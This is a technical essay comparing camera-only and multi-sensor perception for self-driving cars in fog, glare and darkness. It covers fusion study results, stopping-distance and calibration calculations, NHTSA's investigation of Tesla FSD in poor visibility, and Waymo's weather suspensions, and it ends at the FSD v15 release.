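A car needs to know that something is in the road more than it needs the object's precise outline, and radar detects objects in fog much better than lidar does. Paek and colleagues compared how well a radar network and a lidar network of similar design located cars on a map seen from above. In normal weather, the radar network scored 58.5% and the lidar network 56.6%. In fog, radar scored 76.2% and lidar 52.0%. The radar score probably rose because the foggy scenes were easier, since the researchers recorded all of them by day on mountain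 roads or from the roadside. But both networks were tested on the same scenes, so the comparison still favours radar.

The study's most striking gap, 60.3% against 23.1% in sleet, came instead from sleet freezing onto the front of the lidar. Heating or wiping the sensor might recover much of that loss, but heating would not recover the loss in fog.

Pedestrians are the harder test. In *SAMFusion* (2025), Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, some of them from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, combined an ordinary camera, a gated camera, lidar and radar, and tested the system on the recordings from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. For pedestrians between 50 and 80 metres away in fog, its average precision was 34.3%, twice the 17.1% of the best network that used only a camera and lidar. Within 30 metres, the gap was smaller, at 83.2% against 79.3%. The extra sensors therefore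 seem to help most at longer range, where fog hides more, although the two systems also differed in design.

Palladin and colleagues removed sensors from their own system to separate the effect of the sensors from the effect of the design. The table gives the results for pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, in all weather.

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 28.6% | 20.8% |
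| Camera, lidar and radar | 35.0% | 21.0% |
| Gated camera, lidar and radar | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| All four | 35.6% | 26.9% |

Replacing the ordinary camera with the gated one raised the score by 3.4 points at night. It lowered the score by 2.8 points during the day, probably because the gated camera doesn't record colour. Using both cameras gave the best results.

How the network used radar mattered even more than having it. Using radar to help identify possible object locations raised the four-sensor system's daytime score only from 28.9% to 29.5%. The score rose to 35.6% when the network also learned to rely mainly on lidar for nearby objects and increasingly on radar for distant ones. The final version, which also used the gated camera to identify possible locations, reached 40.2%.

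For distant cars in fog, the network using all four sensors scored 53.0%, only slightly more than the best camera-lidar network, at 52.3%. Palladin and colleagues attribute the small difference to how the test was labelled. It left out cars with fewer than five lidar points, so detecting a car that the lidar had missed did not raise the score. Tests labelled with the help of lidar can therefore miss much of what radar adds in fog.

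In simulated fog, Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar improved a camera-lidar network by only about one point, and the gain was no larger in dense fog than in light fog. Their radar covered 43% of the labelled objects because it faced forward. The version with radar also trained for longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

None of these experiments has separate scores for smoke or glare. For those two conditions, the argument for other sensors relies on physics and on single examples, such as Waymo's dust storm example.

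### A larger camera network or a second sensor

The most useful experiment for a carmaker would compare, on the same recordings, a large camera-only network with a smaller one that also uses radar or lidar. There seems to be no published test of this kind that separates the results by weather and light.

The closest evidence comes from two results on *MUSES*. Adding lidar, radar and an event camera to a network with a small image encoder raised its panoptic quality from 46.9% to 53.6%. In a separate camera-only test, Brödermann and colleagues replaced the same small encoder with one that has roughly seven times as many parameters, and mIoU rose from 70.7% to 77.1%. Both gains are between six and seven points, but they are on different metrics, so they can't be compared directly. The second result is also an average over all conditions, so it doesn't show whether the larger network improved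 at night or mostly by day.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, report how many operations several networks needed in their tests on the *K-Radar* recordings. They started with 3D-LRF, which uses only lidar and radar and needs 55 billion operations to process one set of measurements. It scored 64.5% for locating cars. Adding a camera and training everything together raised the number of operations to 395 billion but the score only to 65.7%. Another lidar-radar network, L4DR, scored 77.5% with 140 billion operations.

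So in this case a better design helped far more than seven times the arithmetic. The study didn't include a camera-only network, so it doesn't show that L4DR would beat one of any size. The closest were two networks that combined a camera with radar. One of them, CRN, scored 41.5%, or 66.4% after the researchers added lidar. In fog, lidar raised CRN's score from 66.3% to 87.1%, which also suggests that the fog in these recordings was fairly thin.

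A fair test would give both developers the same recordings and total compute, then count the pedestrians each network missed at each distance. At night, the large camera network might nearly match a network that has a working radar, because the images often contain enough information. For a pedestrian 100 metres away in fog with 50 metres of visibility, the earlier calculation implies that the camera network has almost no chance of matching it.

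### The argument from human eyes

Musk's best-known argument for cameras is that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks make sense as the general solution. He wrote this in a Twitter post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, and Karpathy made a similar argument in 2019. The argument requires that people drive well enough using only visible light, that cameras can record the same light, and that a network can learn to use it as well as a brain does.

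People drive well enough in most conditions, but they also crash in fog. That doesn't matter if a self-driving car only has to match them, but if it has to do better, as Dolgov wants, human performance in fog is a poor standard. Defenders of cameras can reply that a computer might have far fewer crashes than people overall, even if it detected nothing in fog that a person would miss, because it never gets drunk or tired and can monitor every direction at once. That is a good answer if the aim is to reduce total crashes, but the computer would still be no better than an alert person at detecting a pedestrian at twice the visibility distance.

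Cameras don't yet record everything that eyes do. At the centre of their gaze, people with normal sight can see detail that a camera would need about 60 pixels per degree to record. The cameras used for *K-Radar* spread 1,280 pixels over 110 degrees, or about 12 per degree. A pedestrian 100 metres away would be 17 pixels wide at the eye's resolution but between three and four in those images. Drivers can also lower the sun visor or move their heads to see past a dirty patch on the windscreen. Better cameras can close much of the gap in resolution. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* used one with 48 pixels per degree, but its view was only 40 degrees wide, so a car would need nine of them to cover every direction.

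Training matters most for the third step. With enough varied driving data, a network might learn to use clues such as the cyclist's bobbing lights. If a person could find the pedestrian in the camera's image but the network can't, that is a strong reason to keep training.

The example doesn't show that eyes are enough in conditions where people can't see either. A careful driver slows down or stops in thick fog, so the argument supports a camera-only car that does the same, but not one that keeps its speed.

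### When sensors disagree

Musk also wrote that Tesla had turned radar off because vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. In information theory, a second measurement can't remove information that the first one contains, so the best possible program would ignore a useless sensor, but a real network may fail to ignore it and so do worse with radar.

Suppose two sensors each estimate a pedestrian's distance with a typical error of 5 metres. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has an error of only 3.5 metres. Fog then raises the second sensor's error to 20 metres. A network that still averages the two equally now has an error of

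√(5² + 20²) / 2 = 10.3 metres

which is twice as bad as using the first sensor alone. The best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is each sensor's typical error. The second sensor should therefore count for only 6%, and the combined error would be 4.9 metres. The extra sensor does no harm, but only if the network knows how bad it has become.

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* found both outcomes on real roads. The researchers trained all their networks only on clear-weather recordings. The table shows average precision for cars that are moderately difficult to detect. In dense fog, visibility was below 100 metres.

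| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Gated camera | 62.0% | 69.6% | 66.8% |
| Lidar | 57.3% | 54.8% | 25.2% |
| Radar | 8.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| All four, combined in the last step | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.5% |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 85.6% | 88.0% | 81.5% |

In dense fog, the simple combination scored almost ten points lower than the camera alone. It had learned in clear weather to rely on lidar, and it received no signal that the lidar had begun to fail.

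The last network in the table avoided this. It received the entropy, a measure of how much values vary, for each small patch of each sensor's data. Entropy is low where a sensor records little but uniform haze, so the network can give those patches less weight. During training, the researchers also switched off sensors at random so the network wouldn't depend on any one of them. Although it was trained without fog, it scored higher in dense fog than the camera alone.

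Part of this table supports Tesla. The camera did as well in dense fog as in clear weather, and the best combination of four sensors scored only about three points higher. But the foggy scenes were simpler, with fewer cars blocking one another from view, and the scores don't separate near cars from distant ones. The radar network did poorly even in clear weather, because its sensor reported at most 100 points at a time.

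The camera can also hurt performance. Park, Jeong and Yoon divided the *K-Radar* recordings by how much snow, rain or fog covered the camera's view and added a camera to 3D-LRF in two ways.

| Network | Clear view | Partly covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar only | 68.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| Camera added, all trained together | 69.8% | 68.8% | 25.4% |
| Camera added, with a reliability map | 72.2% | 74.5% | 38.4% |

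When the camera's view was fully covered, its image lowered the network's score by 13 points. The reliability map prevented almost all of this loss. To make it, Park and colleagues labelled whole recordings as clean, partly covered or fully covered. They then trained the network to compare the camera's features with those from lidar and radar at the same spot, which should match only when the image is clean. From these comparisons, the network learned to predict how reliable each part of an image was from the image alone. It then reduced the influence of unreliable parts by up to 80%.

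The labels were essential. When L4DR had to learn to estimate reliability without them, trained only on whether it detected the cars, its overall score fell from 78.6% to 76.4%. With the labels and a correction for slightly misaligned sensors, the score rose to 82.0%.

Musk was right that an extra sensor can make a system worse, but both studies solved the problem without removing the sensor. They used a better design and better training, in one case without any recordings of bad weather. Keeping the sensor lets training achieve more. If a car's radar picks up a clear reflection from a pedestrian in thick fog and the network fails to use it, training can correct that.

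Even well-trained sensors will sometimes disagree, so the developer has to choose which mistakes to accept. Suppose that in a certain fog the camera misses 20% of pedestrians and the radar 30%, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian, it misses only 6%, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both detect one, it has very few false alarms but misses 44%. Tesla's older radars didn't measure height, so false alarms from bridges and signs may have been part of what Musk called noise. Newer radars should cause fewer of these false alarms.

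### What the extra hardware costs

The simplest argument for using cameras alone is that other sensors cost money even when they aren't needed. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* cites an estimate that thick fog is present during only 0.01% of typical driving in North America. A robotaxi that drives 5,000 hours a year would spend about half an hour in it. Parking a fleet for that half hour would cost far less than fitting every car with lidar, which isn't much use in thick fog.

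Darkness changes this calculation, because it comes every night. A company that wants to run its cars after dark, as Tesla does in Austin, would use a lidar for thousands of hours a year. The gains from lidar in *MUSES* were also largest at night.

Some of these sensors are much more common than others. Jalopnik points out that ordinary cars already use radar for adaptive cruise control, so it can't be too expensive for a mass-market car. (The article is right that poor visibility has little effect on radar, but wrong to say the same of lidar, which fog impairs.) According to *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles*, Honda offered a thermal camera on its Legend in 2004, and Peugeot offered one on its 508 from 2018. Cameras for short-wave infrared, which lies between near-infrared and thermal, remain uncommon because their detectors are so expensive.

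Every sensor also adds computing time, and cameras often add the most. In the study by Park and colleagues, adding a camera to 3D-LRF cut its speed from 9.8 to 7.0 frames a second. Complete radar measurements also need a lot of storage. Those in *K-Radar* take up about 12 terabytes, compared with 0.4 for the camera images, even though the radar covers only the area ahead of the car. That is one reason many radars report only the strongest points.

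Cheaper cars would bring in extra data. This data would help a lot where the network still has much to learn, such as unusual behaviour on a well-lit street, but much less in thick fog, where extra recordings mostly show fog.

A compromise would be to fit lidar only to the cars that record training data, where it would help label pedestrians who barely show up in the camera images. This could work well at night, because a dark coat at 40 metres still leaves a usable trace across several hundred pixels. Musk's kitten at 25 metres probably leaves too weak a trace even with perfect labels, so the car that encounters it would need its own lidar.

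## Recognising poor visibility and slowing down

A car doesn't need to detect a pedestrian 100 metres away in fog if it drives slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect one. But the system has to estimate how much the fog has shortened that distance.

### Speed and stopping distance

A car travelling at speed v covers some ground while its computer detects an obstacle and the brakes engage, and then slows down at a rate a:

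stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

With a delay t of 0.5 seconds and hard braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 15 + 64 = 79 metres. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a distance D:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aD)

If the system reliably detects people only up to 40 metres away, that speed is about 20 m/s. Fog often comes with a wet road, which lowers the speed further. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, gives friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Its wet-road example uses a coefficient of 0.25, which allows braking of about 2.5 m/s².

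| Road | Braking | Stopping distance from 30 m/s | Highest speed for stopping within 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 m/s² | 79 m | 20.4 m/s (74 km/h) |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 128 m | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) |
| Wet and slippery | 2.5 m/s² | 195 m | 12.9 m/s (47 km/h) |

The car on the unlit road is doing 50 km/h and is 40 metres from the pedestrian in the dark coat. It would need 21 metres to stop if the road were dry and 31 metres if it were wet. If the road were slippery, it would need 46 metres and would hit the pedestrian.

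These speeds assume a stationary obstacle. On a narrow lane, an oncoming car may be on the same strip of road, so each car has to stop in half the distance. With 20 metres each, the limit on a dry road drops to 13.6 m/s.

The car also needs time to slow down. Suppose it drives at 30 m/s into fog in which it can detect people only up to 40 metres away. It can't stop within that distance until it has slowed to 20.4 m/s, which takes about 50 metres with hard braking and 136 metres with gentle braking of 2 m/s². Hard braking on a motorway might also cause a collision from behind. It is therefore much better for the car to recognise the fog before driving into it.

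If a car always follows this rule, a better network mainly lets it drive faster in fog. Extending the range from 40 to 50 metres raises the limit on a dry road from 20.4 to 23.2 m/s.

### An empty road and a hidden pedestrian

When a detector finds nothing, it outputs an empty list, whether the road is clear or fog is hiding someone. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a missed object "leaves no trace at run time", whereas a false alarm produces a box that other software can check.

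The more people a detector misses, the weaker the evidence an empty detection list gives that nobody is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is standing beside a school crossing. If the detector finds 95% of people at that distance, an empty list lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it finds only 36%, as YOLO11m did at night in the tests by Mahin and colleagues, the chance is still 6.6%.

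The planner therefore needs to distinguish road that the system has found to be clear from road it can't assess. In practice, this means estimating the detection range separately and treating everything beyond it as unknown.

An end-to-end model can learn to slow down in fog by copying drivers who do, but it will also copy drivers who go too fast. Even a speed that was sensible for the driver may be too high for the car if its cameras resolve less detail than the driver's eyes did.

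### Estimating how far the camera can see

A blocked lens is the easiest problem to recognise. Dirt stays in the same place in the image while the road moves past, so software can search for patches that hardly change as the car drives. It can detect glare by counting the pixels that have reached their maximum value.

Developers can also train a classifier, a network that sorts whole images into categories such as "clear", "fog" and "glare". In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA names two such components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many of their training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, how often they were right and wrong, and at what confidence they trigger. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases. Raising a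 classifier's threshold reduces braking for harmless mist but makes the car slower to react to dense fog.

Classifiers can also confuse one condition with another. Taylor and colleagues wanted to adjust their detector to the weather, but their camera-only weather estimators failed to distinguish fog from other conditions. Even a correct "fog" label doesn't give the planner the distance in metres that it needs.

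Software can calculate that distance from contrast. By the standard fog formula, the difference in brightness between a lane marking and the road around it shrinks by a factor of e^(−βd). Suppose the camera measures a difference of 1,500 electrons for a marking 20 metres away and 450 for a similar one at 40 metres. Then

β = ln(1,500 / 450) / (40 − 20) = 0.06 per metre

which means a visibility distance of about 50 metres. The method needs similar objects at known distances, so it fails on a road without markings. Patchy fog and drifting smoke also make it unreliable. At night, the car's own headlights illuminate the near marking more than the far one, and the software has to correct for that.

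More training could help the network a great deal in recognising poor visibility, even where it can't help it detect the pedestrian. At twice the visibility distance, the pedestrian covers about 114 pixels, but the fog affects all two million, so the image contains plenty of evidence about the fog. Labels are also easy to get, at least for artificial fog, because the developers choose β when they create it.

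A second sensor can independently check how far the camera sees. If the radar detects a car 80 metres ahead and the camera doesn't, the camera's range has probably shrunk. This only works when there is a car ahead, but a lidar can check its own range on an empty road by using reflections from the road surface. If it normally receives them from up to 60 metres away and now receives them only from the first 25, its range has fallen. A car with only cameras can do something similar with a map, by checking whether it can see a traffic light that should be in view.

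### Disagreement among five models

Developers can also run several networks on the same image and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Vassilev and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with five detectors, two from the YOLO family and three transformers, all trained on the same general collection of photographs.

In a simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). At each distance, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities that five detectors gave for the sign. The standard deviation measures how much the detectors disagree. The researchers counted an approach as safe if the mean reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed above 0.75 afterwards.

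The researchers simulated 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstructions, then 1,056 more that included harsher weather. Fog density and sun height had the largest effect of the weather settings. Disagreement was greatest in dense fog with the sun below the horizon.

The individual cases in the paper are harder to interpret because most also involve a hidden or altered sign. When a parked ambulance partly covered the sign, the mean reached 0.75 at 13.6 metres in clear weather and at 11 to 12 metres on a cloudy night with moderate fog and rain, so the ambulance delayed detection far more than the weather did. When the sign's colours and texture were altered, the mean at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in both good light and simulated glare, but only 0.02 in dense fog with a low sun.

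Disagreement is a useful warning when at least one network still detects something. If one of the five gives a probability of 0.8 and the others give zero, the mean is only 0.16, but the standard deviation is 0.32. If all five give zero, the standard deviation is also zero, so there is no warning. Vassilev and colleagues also set every probability below 0.20 to zero, so five networks that each gave the sign a probability of 0.15 would all be treated as detecting nothing.

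A test with a real car showed that the networks can agree and still be wrong. The car approached a stop sign at 25 mph while a person stood in front of the sign, partly hiding it. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five networks agreed that there was no sign, and their mean output reached 0.75 only just before 13 metres. Thick fog could have the same effect as this obstruction, because all five networks would receive the same poor image.

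The researchers regard a low mean with little disagreement between the networks as a critical indicator that the whole system has failed. But they knew the sign was there, whereas on an unfamiliar road the same result would usually mean there was no sign. Adding more or larger networks wouldn't resolve this ambiguity as long as they all used the same camera.

### Confidence scores in bad weather

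If a detector's confidence values are reliable, about 70% of the detections with a confidence of 70% are correct. Mahin and colleagues tested this with the expected calibration error. They sorted detections into groups with similar confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share that was correct, and averaged the differences:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) · |share correctₘ − average confidenceₘ|

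Here nₘ is the number of detections in group m and N is the total. The table gives the results in percentage points for detectors trained only on clear days.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 nano | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| YOLOv8 medium | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 57.9 |

The larger YOLOv8 was no better calibrated than the smaller one in any condition. Calibration differed far more between designs. The YOLO detectors' confidence values stayed reliable in bad weather, while those of Faster R-CNN and DETR were poor by day and became worse in bad weather. This single experiment tested only two sizes of one design, so it can't rule out a benefit from much larger networks.

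A low average calibration error can also hide large errors in the detections that matter most. Suppose a detector reports 950 boxes with 1% confidence, of which 1% are correct, and 50 boxes with 80% confidence, of which half are correct. Its average calibration error is 1.5 points, but its confidence is 30 points too high for the boxes that would make a car brake.

Developers can often correct unreliable confidence values without retraining the network, by fitting a curve that converts each value into a more accurate one. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) in which this reduced a measure of calibration error in artificial fog from 18.5 to 10.0. The fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Correcting confidence values also doesn't help with objects that the detector never reported. Taylor and colleagues cite Oksuz and colleagues (2023), whose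 detector missed 58% of objects on an unfamiliar driving dataset, although only 13% of its detections were wrong.

Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some of them. Taylor and colleagues tried this with YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, and aimed to miss no more than 20% of objects. For a set of n test images, they chose the highest threshold for which

(n · average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 20%

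The extra 1 is a safety margin for small test sets. With 100 images, the measured share missed has to be 19.2% or less. The expected share missed on new images then stays within 20%, provided they come from the same conditions as the test images.

With a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night, which broke this limit. A separate threshold for night restored the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to brake for. In a collection of real images of fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds met the limit with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A shared threshold missed 25% of objects in the fog.

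Their proposed alternative makes the trade-off explicit. If missing an object is λ times as bad as a false alarm, the system should keep a detection whenever its probability p of being real satisfies

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ at 99, it keeps every box with at least a 1% chance of being real. That may recover a faint pedestrian at night, but only if the detector has drawn a box around them.

### Alerting a human driver

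Once a supervised system recognises poor visibility, it can prompt the driver to take over, but the driver has to be watching the road and needs time to react.

Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds for human drivers. With a 2-second delay, a car at 30 m/s needs 124 metres to stop on a dry road. To stop within 40 metres with the same delay, it can't go faster than 13.5 m/s. If the computer brakes after half a second, the limit is 20.4 m/s. People who have been sitting back while the car drives itself may take longer than 2 seconds to react, so a supervised car should start slowing before the driver responds to the alert.

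The driver's reaction time is also only part of the delay. NHTSA asks Tesla how long its system takes, after poor visibility comes into view, to recognise it, decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver and disengage. If recognition took one second, the alert half a second and the driver's response two seconds, a car moving at 30 m/s would travel 105 metres before the driver braked.

In the nine crashes under investigation, NHTSA suspects the drivers may not have known the system could no longer detect hazards properly. In its letter, NHTSA says that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and asks why. Drivers who aren't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA also quotes Musk's reply to a user who asked about texting while the system drives: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

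### Safe stops and suspended service

A driverless car has nobody to alert, so it has to slow down by itself and, if that isn't enough, reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping somewhere safe. A safe place may be hard to find in fog, and other drivers can't see a car stopped in its lane until they are close. Robotaxis have stalled in fog before.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He was writing about a San Francisco power outage during which Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes. Stopping there in fog would be even more dangerous.

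Operators can also keep their cars out of conditions they can't handle. They set out these limits in the operational design domain, which specifies the roads, weather and light in which a system is meant to drive. In its January *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its domain includes all hours of the day and night and "all rain, fog, and other conditions", but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Waymo (2026) used the same wording in an August statement.

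Neither passage on weather mentions smoke or dust by name or gives a minimum visibility distance. The January letter says the cars tend to drive more slowly as fog gets denser, and that the company can restrict service at certain times or in certain weather. So "all fog" doesn't mean the cars will carry passengers in every fog. Waymo (2022) described simulating weather at every level from single sensors to the whole system, and said its understanding of weather helped it define such limits on service.

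Tesla has described its supervised system in even broader terms. NHTSA's letter quotes Musk as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and the company as saying the system can drive in whiteouts. But Tesla limits its driverless service in Austin, which closes at 11 p.m. and so doesn't run for part of the night.

Waymo's most recent suspensions were because of water on the road. On 18 November 2026, it paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area during heavy rain, after one car had blocked a flooded intersection (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) quotes the app's message that rides would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear".

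Five days later, Waymo suspended the service again, this time before the storm arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). It had already tightened its weather limits in May, when it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven onto flooded roads. UPI (2026) reported that the changes included keeping cars away from areas at risk of flash floods.

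Forecasts can predict a storm days ahead, but they are much less useful for a plume of smoke or a patch of fog on one street. Suspending service is also practical only when the bad weather is rare. Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) cites a one-in-three chance of clouds or fog in San Francisco's forecast. A company that stopped its cars for every foggy forecast there would lose a lot of business, so the cars have to judge the visibility on each street and adjust their speed.

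## What crashes, investigations and road tests show

Tesla sells its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, to car owners, who must stay ready to take over. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was engaged.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

Four crashes prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency lists fog, dust and sun glare together without stating which crash happened in which condition, so outsiders can't count fog and glare crashes separately. In one crash, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, as Krisher reports in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024).

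On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The table compares the 2024 paper with NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
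| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered | about 2.4 million | about 3.2 million |
| Alleged defect | FSD doesn't react appropriately to poor visibility | FSD doesn't recognise poor visibility and warn the driver |

The number of vehicles grew partly because NHTSA added newer model years. The more important change is that the alleged defect now mainly concerns whether the car recognised that its cameras had stopped working well, which is a different question from whether a better network could have detected the pedestrian. Tesla could probably fix the alleged defect with earlier warnings, even if the cameras detected no more than before.

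Neither side seems to dispute the basic history. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar and introduced software to detect poor visibility. It reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to that software the next day.

Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. That is a weak claim, because an earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it. It also implies that the update probably would not have affected the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

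NHTSA hasn't concluded that the cars have a defect. It believes that in the crashes it has reviewed, FSD didn't recognise the poor visibility, or didn't alert the driver, until immediately before impact. It is concerned that the updated software has the same problem as the original, and it plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA also found more crashes in Tesla's answers but doesn't say how many. In each one, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". This is the investigation's most direct evidence that the system failed to detect an object as well as to warn the driver.

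Whether more training could have helped depends on how far ahead those vehicles were, and NHTSA hasn't published the distances. Suppose the visibility distance is 50 metres, in the same daylight as in the earlier example of the pedestrian in fog. The back of a car, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, covers about 1,400 pixels at 50 metres and has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 94. That is plenty of information, so if a network misses the car at this distance, better training might well correct the failure. At 100 metres, the ratio is only about 2.4, which leaves the network little information to use unless the car's rear lights are bright enough to show through the fog.

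### Detection distances and "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. In one, it asked how far away FSD can detect an object, and how far away it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. In the same request, NHTSA asked how accurately the system measures an object's relative speed in those conditions. A camera has to infer that speed from changes in the image.

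For conditions that vary in severity, NHTSA wants Tesla to give the fog density or visibility range for each distance. Without it, the distances would be almost meaningless, because "fog" can mean anything from haze to visibility of 25 metres. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to change.

These figures would help to show what a larger training run could achieve. In the earlier fog example, with visibility of 50 metres, the camera could in principle detect a pedestrian at about 88 metres in a single frame. More training could add little if FSD already detected pedestrians at 80 metres in similar fog. A detection distance of 30 metres would mean that the network, its training or the image processing was losing most of the available range. Engineers would have to repeat the calculation for Tesla's cameras, which differ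 from the one in the example.

The list doesn't include darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear, and it notes that headlights may clear darkness, as wipers may clear rain. The investigation will therefore probably reveal little about the pedestrian in the dark coat, even if it ends in a recall.

For each crash, NHTSA also wants the speed at impact, the time since the last visibility alert and the video. It asks whether the car had the photon-counting update and whether that update would have improved detection. The videos could be especially useful because engineers could check whether the missed vehicle is visible in them.

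NHTSA also asks about "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It requests the emails and meeting notes about the document, the test records behind it and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

The contents of Tesla's document "Radar Saves Us" are not public. Its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical situation, as Playtech's Romanian news article *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out. The title doesn't prove that Tesla regards the removal of radar as a mistake.

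NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, photon counting and the individual crashes. Tesla still had to answer the request for detection distances by 12 August. None of these answers appears to be public. A timeline that Digital Trends published in October lists neither a recall nor a closure of the investigation.

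Even if Tesla has answered in full, outsiders may learn little. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths, from newer crashes, in federal records and raised the same concern about redactions. Those records report that FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, was engaged, but that alone doesn't connect the deaths with poor visibility.

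### What happened after Tesla removed radar

Tesla removed radar from its new cars and, as Jalopnik notes, also turned it off in older ones, so current crash records can't be used to compare Teslas with radar to camera-only ones. Tesla may have made that comparison itself. NHTSA has asked it for any tests in poor visibility from before or after the change, and for comparisons between versions of the system.

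A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in February 2022, gives some indirect evidence. It covered sudden braking in about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported that the car had slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while traveling at highway speed with nothing ahead. After duplicates were removed, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports incidents in about 25,900 cars and no collisions.

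Complaints to NHTSA began to climb in November 2021, a few months after Tesla removed radar, and the agency found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone. Musk had said that radar added noise, but if it had been the main cause of false alarms, they should have become rarer without it. The timing doesn't prove that removing radar caused the braking, because complaints also rose around news reports, a recall and the start of the investigation.

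Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA received 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some owners may have stopped reporting, but the fall is large enough to suggest that the updates and later versions helped. The agency closed the case in June 2026 because it saw little danger to drivers, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

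This case partly supports Tesla. Many of the drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road, conditions in which a camera gets plenty of light. Software could learn to tell a shadow from an obstacle without any new sensor. Reducing false alarms safely is harder in fog, because a change that prevents braking for mist may also prevent braking for a stopped car.

### Version 15 as a possible test

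On 21 November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a group of early users, with a wider release planned for December. According to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the new vision encoder was "trained on millions of internet videos" and improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25.

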